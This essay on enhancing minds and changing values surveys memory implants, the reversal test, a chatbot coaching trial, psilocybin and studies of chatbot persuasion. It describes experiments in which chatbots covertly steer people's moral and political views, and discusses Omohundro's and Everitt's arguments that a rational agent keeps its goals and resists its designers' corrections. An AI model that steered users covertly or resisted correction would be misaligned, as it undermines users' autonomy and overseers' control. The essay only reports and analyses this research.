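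Kahana's company, Nia Therapeutics, is developing a permanent implant for people with memory loss after a traumatic brain injury. The company reports a 19% improvement in recall in a sham-controlled study of epilepsy patients with a history of such injuries. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration gave the implant a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not approval. In *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, Kahana and Rizzuto describe tests of an early version in sheep. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in August that the company was preparing to start clinical trials in 2027. Nobody yet knows whether better recall of word lists over a few sessions would lead to better memory for conversations and appointments over several years.

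### What implants might add for healthy people

Brain–computer interfaces connect the brain directly to a computer. Some already let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech using their brain signals. They give people a new way to carry out their decisions without improving the decisions themselves.

In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) discuss implants that would improve the minds of healthy people. Such an implant might let someone search a database by thinking of a question, or hold more steps of an argument in mind at once. Gordon and Seth expect these devices to raise questions about privacy, autonomy and inequality, and about what a conscious self is.

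These uses remain conjecture. The Pennsylvania system only makes a patient's brain more likely to store a word the patient is already studying. To deliver an unfamiliar fact or a line of reasoning, an implant would need to produce the right activity in a particular person's brain, and researchers do not know how to do that. A healthy person would also have to risk brain surgery for some benefits that a phone already provides.

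### Whether a sharper later self judges better

Suppose a treatment could safely make a chess teacher much more intelligent. Beforehand, she worries that she will lose interest in her pupils. Afterwards, she has lost interest in them, and she says her worry was foolish.

The teacher's later verdict seems to deserve extra weight because, unlike someone whose mood has changed, she may understand more than she did before. She can follow longer arguments and foresee more consequences, and she remembers what her old life was like. John Stuart Mill argued that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, and only the later self has experienced both kinds of mind.

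But greater ability does not by itself improve anyone's values. A fraudster with a better memory can keep track of more lies. Intelligence does help people correct values that rest on a mistake, as when a gambler learns enough about probability to see that his system cannot work. The teacher's later judgment is more persuasive if she can identify a similar mistake in her earlier reasoning. If she has simply stopped enjoying the company of children, being more intelligent does not make her a better judge of whether that was a loss.

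She should also be able to demonstrate the improvement on a test before anyone defers to her judgement because of it. The stimulant experiments show that people can feel sharper without thinking better.

### The reversal test

The teacher might refuse the treatment because she thinks very clever people are easily bored and impatient with others. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest a way to check such reasons. Here, the test is to ask whether she would accept a safe treatment that made her slightly less intelligent, since by her own reasoning it should make her more patient and less easily bored.

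If she refuses that too, she seems to believe that either raising or lowering her intelligence would make things worse. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because her intelligence depends on genes, schooling and luck, and nobody set these to produce the level that would be best for her. Under the test, she therefore has to explain why her present level is so good. If she can't, she may be showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one.

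This bias seems to be common. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

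The teacher may still have a good answer, because her marriage, friendships and work have all developed around the mind she has now, and a large change in either direction could disrupt them. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord accept that preferring the status quo is sometimes justified. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke argues that defenders of the status quo have a reply that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

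Bostrom and Ord were also asking whether enhancement would have good consequences overall, not whether a particular person should want it. They concede that it isn't necessarily irrational to grow attached to something one already has, and that attachment is a large part of what the teacher has to weigh. The test can reveal that a reason for refusing is weak without establishing that she ought to accept.

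### Agar's objection to radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends attachments of this kind in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He supports moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. He objects to radical enhancement, which would go far beyond those levels.

Agar argues that people value activities partly because they can accurately imagine what it is like to do them. The teacher can admire a grandmaster's game because she knows what it is like to search for a good move, but she cannot imagine seeing every important line of play at once. After a radical enhancement, the games she used to love might no longer challenge her, and her pupils' discoveries might seem trivial. She would probably come to value other things, but Agar thinks she should decide by what she values now. He compares the change to the replacement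 of people in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, who have good reason to resist even though their replacements are content.

Danaher (2014) explains in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?* that this argument covers only the internal goods of an activity, such as the pleasure of working out a move. Radical enhancement might also bring external goods, such as a cure for a disease, and patients would not care whether they could imagine how the scientist thought of it. Agar replies that people can often get such goods by improving their tools instead of themselves. The spread of capable AI strengthens this reply, since a researcher can now use a powerful system without changing her own mind to match it.

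A review of Agar's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that computers have already extended human intellect far beyond what was possible in the eighteenth century, and that someone making Agar's argument back then might have condemned them, apparently wrongly. But a chess program did not change what the teacher enjoys. She can switch it off and play her pupils as before, which she could not do if the program's ability had become her own.

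Agar's argument is strongest for sudden and very large changes. Children also outgrow games they once loved, and few adults regret having grown up, but growing up takes many years and usually happens alongside friends who are changing too. An adult who changed as much within a week might outgrow everyone she loved. No enhancement in the stimulant or memory trials came close to that scale.

### The implant that a patient had to give up

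The experience of Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, shows why making enhancements reversible may not be enough of a safeguard.

In 2010 Leggett joined a trial of an implant made by the American company NeuroVista. Electrodes recorded her brain activity, and a device warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medicine in time. The implant provided only warnings and did not stimulate her brain. It made her feel able to go out and make decisions with a confidence she had never had, and she came to regard it as part of herself.

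NeuroVista then ran out of money, and the participants had to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers but couldn't. Long after the removal, she was still grieving for what she had lost. In 2023 the ethicists Frederic Gilbert and Marcello Ienca and the neurologist Mark Cook, who had led the trial, published an account of her case and asked whether removing such a device could violate human rights.

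Medically, removing the implant returned her to her earlier condition. But she had built habits, plans and expectations around it, so removing it disrupted her psychological connectedness and narrative identity, perhaps more than receiving it had.

A simpler explanation for her grief is that she had lost her protection against seizures, and anyone might mourn the loss of an effective treatment. We cannot tell from a single case whether she was mourning that or a part of herself. Either way, she could not choose whether or when to reverse the change, because the device depended on a company that could fail. Someone who relies on an AI assistant to remember names, plans and the reasons for past decisions could also lose those abilities if the company behind it closed, even though no operation would be involved.

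## How far drugs, coaching and chatbots change values and character

The lawyer who wants to lose her ambition is asking for a change in her values rather than a sharper mind or a better mood. She wants to care less about something she has cared about since her twenties.

Researchers have studied changes to traits, values and opinions. A personality trait is a usual way of thinking, feeling and behaving, such as being sociable or well organised. A value is something a person considers important in general, such as achievement or tradition, and people differ mainly in how they rank their values. An opinion is a view on a particular matter, such as a tax or a colleague's conduct. The lawyer's ambition is partly a trait and partly a value, but most experiments with chatbots have measured opinions.

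### Coaching for a trait that people chose to change

The best starting point for changes people ask for is a trial of a smartphone coach called PEACH. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, randomly assigned 1,523 adults either to begin three months of coaching at once or to wait a month first. Participants chose a trait to raise or lower. Twice a day they exchanged messages with a chatbot, which gave them information, small tasks to try in everyday life, feedback and encouragement (*Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*). Stieger, Nißen and colleagues published the plan for the trial in 2018, in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, so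 the chatbot belongs to an earlier generation than today's assistants.

People who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile. Those who wanted less rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (0.35), but the decreases they reported (0.22) could have been due to chance. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended.

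The observers' ratings matter because someone who has worked for months at becoming more sociable has a motive to believe that it worked. A partner who knows about the coaching may also expect an improvement, but experiences the person's behaviour directly. The trial's weaker point is its control group, which waited only a month before receiving coaching too, so the later results compare people with their own starting point. Some may have signed up when they were unusually dissatisfied with themselves and would have improved anyway. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a later analysis of the same data, also notes that having the goal of changing one's personality can itself start a change.

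More than three-quarters of the participants wanted less negative emotion (26.7%), more conscientiousness (26.1%) or more extraversion (24.6%). Most employers and families would welcome these changes. The lawyer wants to strive less, which is close to the opposite of becoming more conscientious, and her firm would reward her whenever she went back to striving. She might also change her habits without changing her values, and go home at six each evening still believing that a partnership mattered most.

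Some newer tools use generative AI to show people a version of themselves they would like to become. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested videos that put participants' faces onto fitter people exercising. In a four-week study with 31 people, those who watched the videos sustained higher performance than the control group, though their improvement slowed after two weeks. In an earlier one-week test, motivational messages in a copy of the participant's own voice had no significant effect. The researchers measured exercise performance, so we don't know whether anyone came to value fitness more.

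### AI that rewrites a person's own story

An assistant can also work directly on how people describe themselves. In cognitive reframing, a standard therapy technique, a person learns to replace a harsh thought such as "I ruin everything" with a fairer one. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, then reframed each account, writing in the first person, and participants rated both versions.

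On five-point scales, people rated the rewritten account on average 1.29 points lower than their own for how well it fitted who they currently were, but 0.61 points higher for how well it fitted who they wanted to be. Their sense that the text was theirs fell by 1.93 points. Their negative feelings eased by 0.61 points, while their positive feelings barely changed.

Some loss of ownership was inevitable because a machine had written the text, but the reasons people gave were more informative. One participant objected to a sentence about committing to embrace a unique identity because it sounded too certain to say aloud. Another, whose visa kept him from visiting his family, dismissed a line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk". A third had wanted to keep the tension in her story, which the model had removed. But several people found suggestions easier to accept when they were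 written in the first person, because the words then seemed to be their own.

The study had no control group and consisted of a single session in 2024, with a model that is now old. Its ratings also describe a text, not a person. If an assistant wrote the lawyer an account of her life in which work came second, she might recognise the woman she wants to be and learn something about her goal, but this would not show that she had moved closer to it.

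### Psilocybin and values

People often say that psilocybin, the main psychoactive substance in magic mushrooms, changed what matters to them. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, tested this with data from a safety trial at King's College London. The volunteers had agreed to take the drug but had not asked for any particular change in their values. Of 89 healthy adults, 30 took a single dose of 10 mg, 30 took 25 mg and 29 took a placebo. COMPASS Pathways, which makes this form of the drug, paid for the trial.

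The participants filled in a standard personality questionnaire before the dose and 8 and 85 days after it. Both times after the dose, they also completed the Life Changes Inventory, which psychologists designed for people who have come close to death. They rated how much each of 50 attitudes had changed since the experience, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The table gives the differences from placebo on day 85.

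| Attitude | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 items | +0.39 | +0.37 |
| Appreciation of life | +0.63 | +0.52 |
| Self-acceptance | +0.51 | +0.52 |
| Concern for others | +0.38 | +0.51 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.25 | −0.10 (not significant) |

Neither dose significantly changed any of the five personality traits compared with placebo. Participants answered the same personality questions before and after the session, but on the Life Changes Inventory they judged afterwards how much they had changed. Almost everyone could tell whether they had received the drug, and those who expected it to transform them may have answered accordingly. The results therefore don't establish that psilocybin changes people's values but not their character.

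Participants in the same trial also completed questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility before and after the dose, and the groups' scores did not differ. If psilocybin had made people care more about others, these scores would probably have shown some sign of it. The Life Changes Inventory may therefore have mainly measured people's belief that they had changed, rather than actual change. However, groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest effect on personality, and about a third of the participants had taken psilocybin before, so they may have had less left to learn from it.

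Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues also found that people who had felt more euphoria and unity with the world during the session reported more change in their values, with a correlation of 0.51 on day 8 and 0.31 on day 85. They infer that the experience helps produce the change. But people who have had an overwhelming experience also have more reason to believe it changed them.

People report more dramatic changes in interviews. All ten people interviewed for *The phenomenology of psilocybin* (Metastasio, Prevete and colleagues, 2025) reported lasting insights into their lives and values. But the researchers had advertised on social media for people with a meaningful psilocybin experience to describe, so people for whom little had happened were unlikely to reply.

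The drop in concern with worldly achievement is the closest result to what the lawyer wants. The drop was a quarter of a point at the lower dose, but the higher dose, which should have done more if the effect were real, had no clear effect by day 85. She also could not choose that change alone and would have to accept whatever else the drug did to her outlook. Whether anyone can properly consent to such an experience in advance is a separate problem.

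### Brief conversations that shift moral judgements

Chatbots can change people's moral judgements without telling them that this is the aim. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral the acts in a set of scenarios were. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. They rated all the scenarios again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so again 14 to 16 days later.

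When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings hardly changed for the scenarios that participants discussed with the neutral chatbot.

The main difficulty is that the chatbot's direction depended on each person's first rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people repeat them, because they are partly due to chance. Someone who gives the manager an 8 on a bad day might give a 7 on an ordinary one. In this experiment, that drift would look exactly like successful persuasion. The neutral scenarios do not rule this out, because they mixed high and low first ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues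 report that additional analyses excluded this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have dealt with it more cleanly.

They also write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but their own tests found no significant difference between the ratings given straight after the conversation and those given at the follow-up, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted. Participants may also have noticed the influence. They found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but they could still have seen that one of them was arguing a case.

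The title's claim about "human moral values" goes further than the ratings support. A person who becomes half a point more forgiving of nepotism judges certain acts less harshly, but may value fairness as much as ever. The participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed only slightly and inconsistently, though one might expect them to shift along with the ratings.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly, with a questionnaire that shows how people rank them. They gave 200 American adults real dilemmas and asked what they would advise. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.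 The researchers had told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or promote any value.

Even so, people who had the conversation moved towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) than those who read the summary. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. All three models shifted people's values in much the same direction, and how much participants liked the assistant did not predict how far they moved.

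By the next dilemma, which everyone answered without AI, the difference from the control group was close to zero. The median session lasted about 29 minutes, so the effect faded within minutes. Conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading, and the extra thinking time might explain part of the effect.

Even if the lawyer talks through her request with a perfectly neutral assistant, the conversation itself could briefly make achievement seem more important to her. This might not happen, because the participants were advising strangers rather than examining their own lives. But an answer she gives in the last minute of such a conversation is a poor record of what she values.

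### Open and hidden persuasion

A single conversation can have a much larger effect when the assistant openly argues for something. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

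The experiment shows that hidden steering is likely to have very little effect in ordinary use. It does not prove that secrecy itself weakens arguments, because the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention the policy, while the open conversation was entirely about it.

Open argument also worked in other experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and almost three times as good as the canvassers at raising real money for charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on what people did as well as on what they said. AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of relevant information quickly. Coached experts could match it when Hackenburg and colleagues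 limited it to human speed and message length.

The effect partly fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If a 21-point shift faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 points would be left.

Without instructions to persuade, models seem to have little influence on political positions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear effect when researchers told a model to argue for a side, but none when it only gave information. This is compatible with the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, because they measured the ranking of values within minutes of a dilemma, when a temporary change in emphasis was most likely to show.

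In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that despite these experiments, there is no evidence of AI persuading people on any scale in real life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggest this is because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an argument. That reason does not apply to a person who asks to be persuaded. The lawyer would start the conversation herself and come back the next evening, so the larger effects of open persuasion are more relevant to her than the tiny effect of covert argument.

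### What talk alone can be expected to do

| Study | What changed | Did people ask for it? | Size | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stieger and colleagues | A chosen personality trait | Yes | Up 0.52 or down 0.58 standard deviations by self-report; up 0.35 according to observers | Three months after coaching |
| Yang and colleagues | How well a text fitted the desired self | They took part in reframing but set no goal | Up 0.61 on a five-point scale | Same session |
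| Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues | Attitudes that people said had changed | No | About 0.4 on a scale from −2 to +2 | Day 85 |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings of particular acts | No | Down 0.7 or up 1.5 on a nine-point scale | 14 to 16 days |
| Rahman and colleagues | The ranking of values | No | 0.31 to 0.43 on a six-point scale | Gone by the next task |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | An opinion on one policy | No | 0.034 standard deviations covertly, 0.36 openly | After the eight weeks |

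Ranking these changes by size would be misleading. Teng and colleagues report a leniency effect of 0.83 to 1.05 standard deviations. The first ratings in the leniency comparison were all above 5, so they varied little, and dividing a half-point shift by that small spread makes the effect look about twice as large as that of three months' coaching. The changes also differ in kind, since becoming more outgoing affects every party and meeting, while a new view of one policy may never affect anything else.

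The longest-lasting changes in these studies came from three months of daily practice and from a powerful drug experience, though it is unclear how much the drug changed. The evidence that conversation produces lasting change is weaker. Eight weeks of covert argument hardly moved opinion, and more than half the effect of an openly persuasive conversation had faded after a month. Most of the conversation experiments also dealt with public issues or other people's conduct, which are less central to a person's life than the lawyer's ambition is to hers. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 earlier experiments without chatbots, in which psychologists tried to shift people's values by, for example, having them think through the reasons for a particular value. The effects were small to medium, and one 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Deliberate work on a specific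 value can therefore have effects that last at least a few weeks.

Suppose the lawyer's assistant agrees to try. Some of her ambition probably rests on beliefs, for instance that partners have more control over their time or that her parents would be ashamed if she stopped. AI persuades mainly by supplying information, so it might well change her mind about partners' control over their time within an evening. It can do much less about the part of her ambition that isn't a belief, such as the lift she gets from winning. The coaching trial suggests that she would do better to change that part by practising living differently for months, for example by turning down a case or leaving at six. An assistant can help with that, but she would do most of the work outside the conversation.

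The assistant doesn't need to hide what it is doing or distort the truth, because the evidence gives no reason to think that covert steering would work better than open argument. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models that were allowed to lie could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as they could weaken it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the conspiracy. An assistant that keeps to the truth will therefore lose most of its power to persuade the person of something false.

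Both of them could also easily think the effort had succeeded when it had not. After a month of conversations about the emptiness of status, she will probably say that she has changed, much as the psilocybin volunteers did. She would learn more by answering the same questions about her priorities before she starts and again some weeks after the last conversation, and by asking a friend who sees her at work. The friend would notice if she still checked her email at midnight after saying she no longer cared about the partnership. These checks would not show whether the change was legitimate.

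The believer wants certainty that no argument could shake, which conversation has not been able to produce. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had grown stronger lost that increase when a model later corrected what they had heard. An assistant could strengthen the believer's faith for a time, but a good argument against it could still weaken it.

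## When a chosen change of values is legitimate

Suppose an assistant could remove the lawyer's ambition tonight. By her present standards this looks like a mistake, because tomorrow she would stop working toward partnership and would probably never make partner. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a rational agent will try to keep its goals because, whatever it wants, it is more likely to get it if its future self wants it too. If that holds for people, nobody could rationally choose to change their basic values.

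### The argument for keeping one's goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. At each step, the agent in its model chooses what to do in the world and which utility function to have next, where a utility function is a rule that scores how good each course of events is. In one example, a program meant to win at chess discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Whether it makes the replacement depends on how it evaluates the future.

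A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then, so it switches to one that always gives the maximum score. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now, so it is indifferent to switching and may ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts that its altered self would stop trying to win, so it keeps its goal.

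The core of the proof compares the agent's present utility function, *u*, with a possible replacement, *u′*. Let *V*(*u*) be the score, measured by *u*, of a future in which the agent does whatever is best according to *u*. Let *V*(*u′*) be the score, still measured by *u*, of a future in which it does whatever is best according to *u′*. Then *V*(*u*) can't be lower than *V*(*u′*), because no behaviour scores higher on *u* than the behaviour that is best by *u*. A perfectly rational, realistic agent will therefore make only changes that don't lower its score as measured by *u*. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) already contained a similar result for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain by it.

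The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must foresee how the change will affect its behaviour, judge the result by its present goals, and always choose the best option. Its utility function must not score the change itself, and its environment must not reward or punish it for changing.

Small errors in choice can lead to large losses when an agent can modify itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may pick an option slightly worse than the best. If the permitted error is ε and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, the most it can lose after *t* steps is the smaller of ε/γ^(*t*−1) and 1/(1−γ), the total value available. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at worst 0.01 out of 10 at the first step and all 10 by step 67. Discounting makes a disaster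 that far off count for very little now, so an agent that tolerates small losses may accept a change that leads to it. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs do not deteriorate in this way.

Some philosophers reject the argument even for perfect agents. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that someone who drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal she still has. In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever anyone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue it. A critic quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants a wall painted blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she makes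 her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knowingly gives it up.

The critic is right about Marian, but some wants are like Ronya's. People want cake only while they feel like eating it, whereas Marian wants the wall to be blue even if she stops caring about it. The lawyer's ambition could be of either kind. If she wants the partnership only because she craves winning, she loses little when the craving goes. But if she wants to show younger women at her firm that they can make partner, she has a reason now to object to a future in which she stops trying.

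### Why people do not fit the theorem neatly

The lawyer violates the condition that an agent's goals must not concern the change itself, because one of her current goals is to stop being ambitious. If that goal matters enough to her, changing is the better choice by her present values.

She also has no single utility function to protect. She values success, sleep and her friends, and which she puts first may depend on the day. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people want to be consistent but settle such conflicts differently depending on their circumstances and how the issue is presented. For someone like her, changing a value may be a way to settle an old conflict.

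People also suspect that some of their values are wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent with a badly specified goal would resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and we would call a person who resisted correction in this way unreasonably stubborn.

A person's present values may not be the only ones that should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes deliberating for a long time over whether to adopt a child, a choice that might change what he valued. He proposes that someone facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective of earlier and later selves with different values. Their present values would then count towards the decision without settling it.

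The goal-preservation argument supports only a presumption against changing one's values. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards keeping one's desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. A person therefore needs a reason to give up something she cares about, but a strong enough reason can outweigh the bias, and the lawyer may have one.

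### Gandhi and the pills

A rational person might still choose a series of changes that she would have rejected as a whole. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with an imaginary Gandhi, who refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. Someone then offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he takes the pill. Then he gets the same offer again.

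Suppose that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five percentage points less reluctant than himself, but no more.

| Reluctance now | Lowest level he accepts now | Money received | Would the original Gandhi accept his present state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | Nothing | Yes |
| 95% | 90% | $5 million | Yes, but no further |
| 90% | 85% | $10 million | No |
| 50% | 45% | $50 million | No |
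| 5% | 0% | $95 million | No |

The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But after one pill his limit has moved to 94%, and each further pill lowers it again, so he is always five pills away from stopping. No pill takes him past the limit he holds when he swallows it. He ends with $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

Each step looks acceptable to Gandhi because the one before it changed the standard by which he judges it, as happened with the patient who always wanted half a volt more. Gandhi could avoid the slide by foreseeing it and refusing the first pill, but then he would give up five million dollars that he could have taken safely. Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary point that a person commits in advance not to cross. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doubted he would keep his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to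 a friend, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth.

The 95% Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90%. But he still doesn't want to become a murderer, and he can see that if he breaks the first promise, he has little reason to trust the second. He now has to choose between keeping the one fence that might hold and probably becoming a murderer, rather than between 95% and 94%.

The lawyer's values could also drift further than she intended if she asked her assistant every month to help her care slightly less about work. She might begin by wanting her evenings back and end up indifferent to whether her clients lose. It would help to write down at the start that she wants to remain a lawyer who prepares her cases properly, and to check each request against that.

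However, a fence protects its builder's standards whether or not those standards are good. A bigot might take pills that each make him 1% less hostile to his neighbours. He too might plan to stop after five, even though continuing would improve him. We want Gandhi to stop because we already think murder is wrong. An assistant helping people who disagree about values would need a test based on how the change happens, not only on where it leads.

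### Tests of legitimacy

A legitimate change of values leaves the person's agency intact, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to tell whether a change does this. The simplest test, based on Frankfurt's idea of second-order preferences, is whether the person wants to have the new value. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people with racist or sexist instincts they would rather not have. They add that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. So the lawyer's passing wish to be less driven would not by itself justify removing an ambition she acts on every day.

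Many theorists try to improve this test by asking what the person would want after calm reflection, with full information and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions already favour one kind of person. Someone else may think her true preferences show when she is angry or in love. The choice of conditions therefore depends on the same preferences about preferences that the reflection was supposed to test.

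Endorsement also concerns only the resulting values, not how the person came to hold them. A woman may want to love her job but not want her employer to drug her into it. Franklin and colleagues therefore add "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how one's preferences form. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. By this standard, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately working on one's character are fine. The test works well for the employer's drug but is less useful when a person says they don't care how the change is made.

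Nora Ammann, a researcher who has written on AI and value change, asks how far people determine the change in their values themselves and whether they can slow it, stop it or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Finley watches what a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's does not. Finley's is somewhere between, because nobody coerced Finley, but the system wasn't designed mainly to broaden Finley's tastes.

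This test can distinguish cases that endorsement alone cannot, because Elsa may endorse her love of jazz as warmly as Daniel endorses his. But the test is too strict if it requires that the person be able to stop at every moment. Someone who takes psilocybin can't end the session halfway through, but they might choose it carefully and spend months deciding what to make of it. It seems enough that they can reconsider afterwards.

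Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, raises a deeper difficulty. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already cared about. If they don't, it is hard to see how the change was her own doing. Callard answers that the value a person is moving towards can explain the change. An aspirant, such as Daniel at his first concerts, acts for the sake of a value he only dimly grasps, and relies on that dim grasp until he can see the value clearly.

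Aspiration explains why effort can matter to legitimacy, since Daniel learns what is good about jazz by listening. The lawyer can also ask whether she has glimpsed something in a quieter life, perhaps during a month of leave, that she can aspire to. If she only wants to stop hurting, she is trying to get away from a value without yet having another to move towards. That might still be reasonable, but it isn't aspiration, and neither is taking a pill that works overnight. Aspiration is a good sign but not a requirement, because a drinker who loses her craving through an injection has not learned to value anything new, yet her change may be perfectly legitimate.

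In historical accounts of autonomy, it matters how a person came to have a value. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann has chosen over many years to devote herself to her work. Beth was easy-going until her dean secretly had her brainwashed to share Ann's values. They now work equally hard and are equally happy about it, so a test based only on their present minds would treat them alike. But Beth's devotion isn't her own in the way Ann's is. John Christman, another philosopher, suggests asking whether the person would have resisted the process if she had been able to watch it happen and think clearly about it, as the easy-going Beth surely would have.

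If Beth had asked for the treatment, her history would include her own decision, and the case would be much less disturbing. It would still matter whether she understood the treatment and chose it freely, or whether the dean had threatened to dismiss her. Conversations with an assistant can also become part of a user's history, particularly if the assistant has an incentive to make the user easier to please.

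### Approval that the change itself produces

The person's later approval is not enough to make a change legitimate, although asking whether she is glad is easier than applying any of these tests. The change may itself have produced her gladness, as with the lawyer's delight in her quieter life. If later approval were enough, the worst forms of indoctrination would pass most easily, because the people who had undergone them would not object.

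A person's approval of a change can be weak evidence that the change was good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a change has an even chance of being good for someone. If she would approve of a good change 95% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, her approval raises the probability that it was good from 50% to only 51%. If she would approve of a bad change only 30% of the time, her approval raises it to 76%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on whether she could still have noticed if something had gone wrong.

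Approval given before a change of values can be unreliable too. The change cannot have caused it, but something else, such as exhaustion, may have, and the person knows less at that point about what the new life is like. Nor should we dismiss every judgement that a change helped to produce, since we would then have to dismiss an educated woman's opinion that her schooling was worthwhile.

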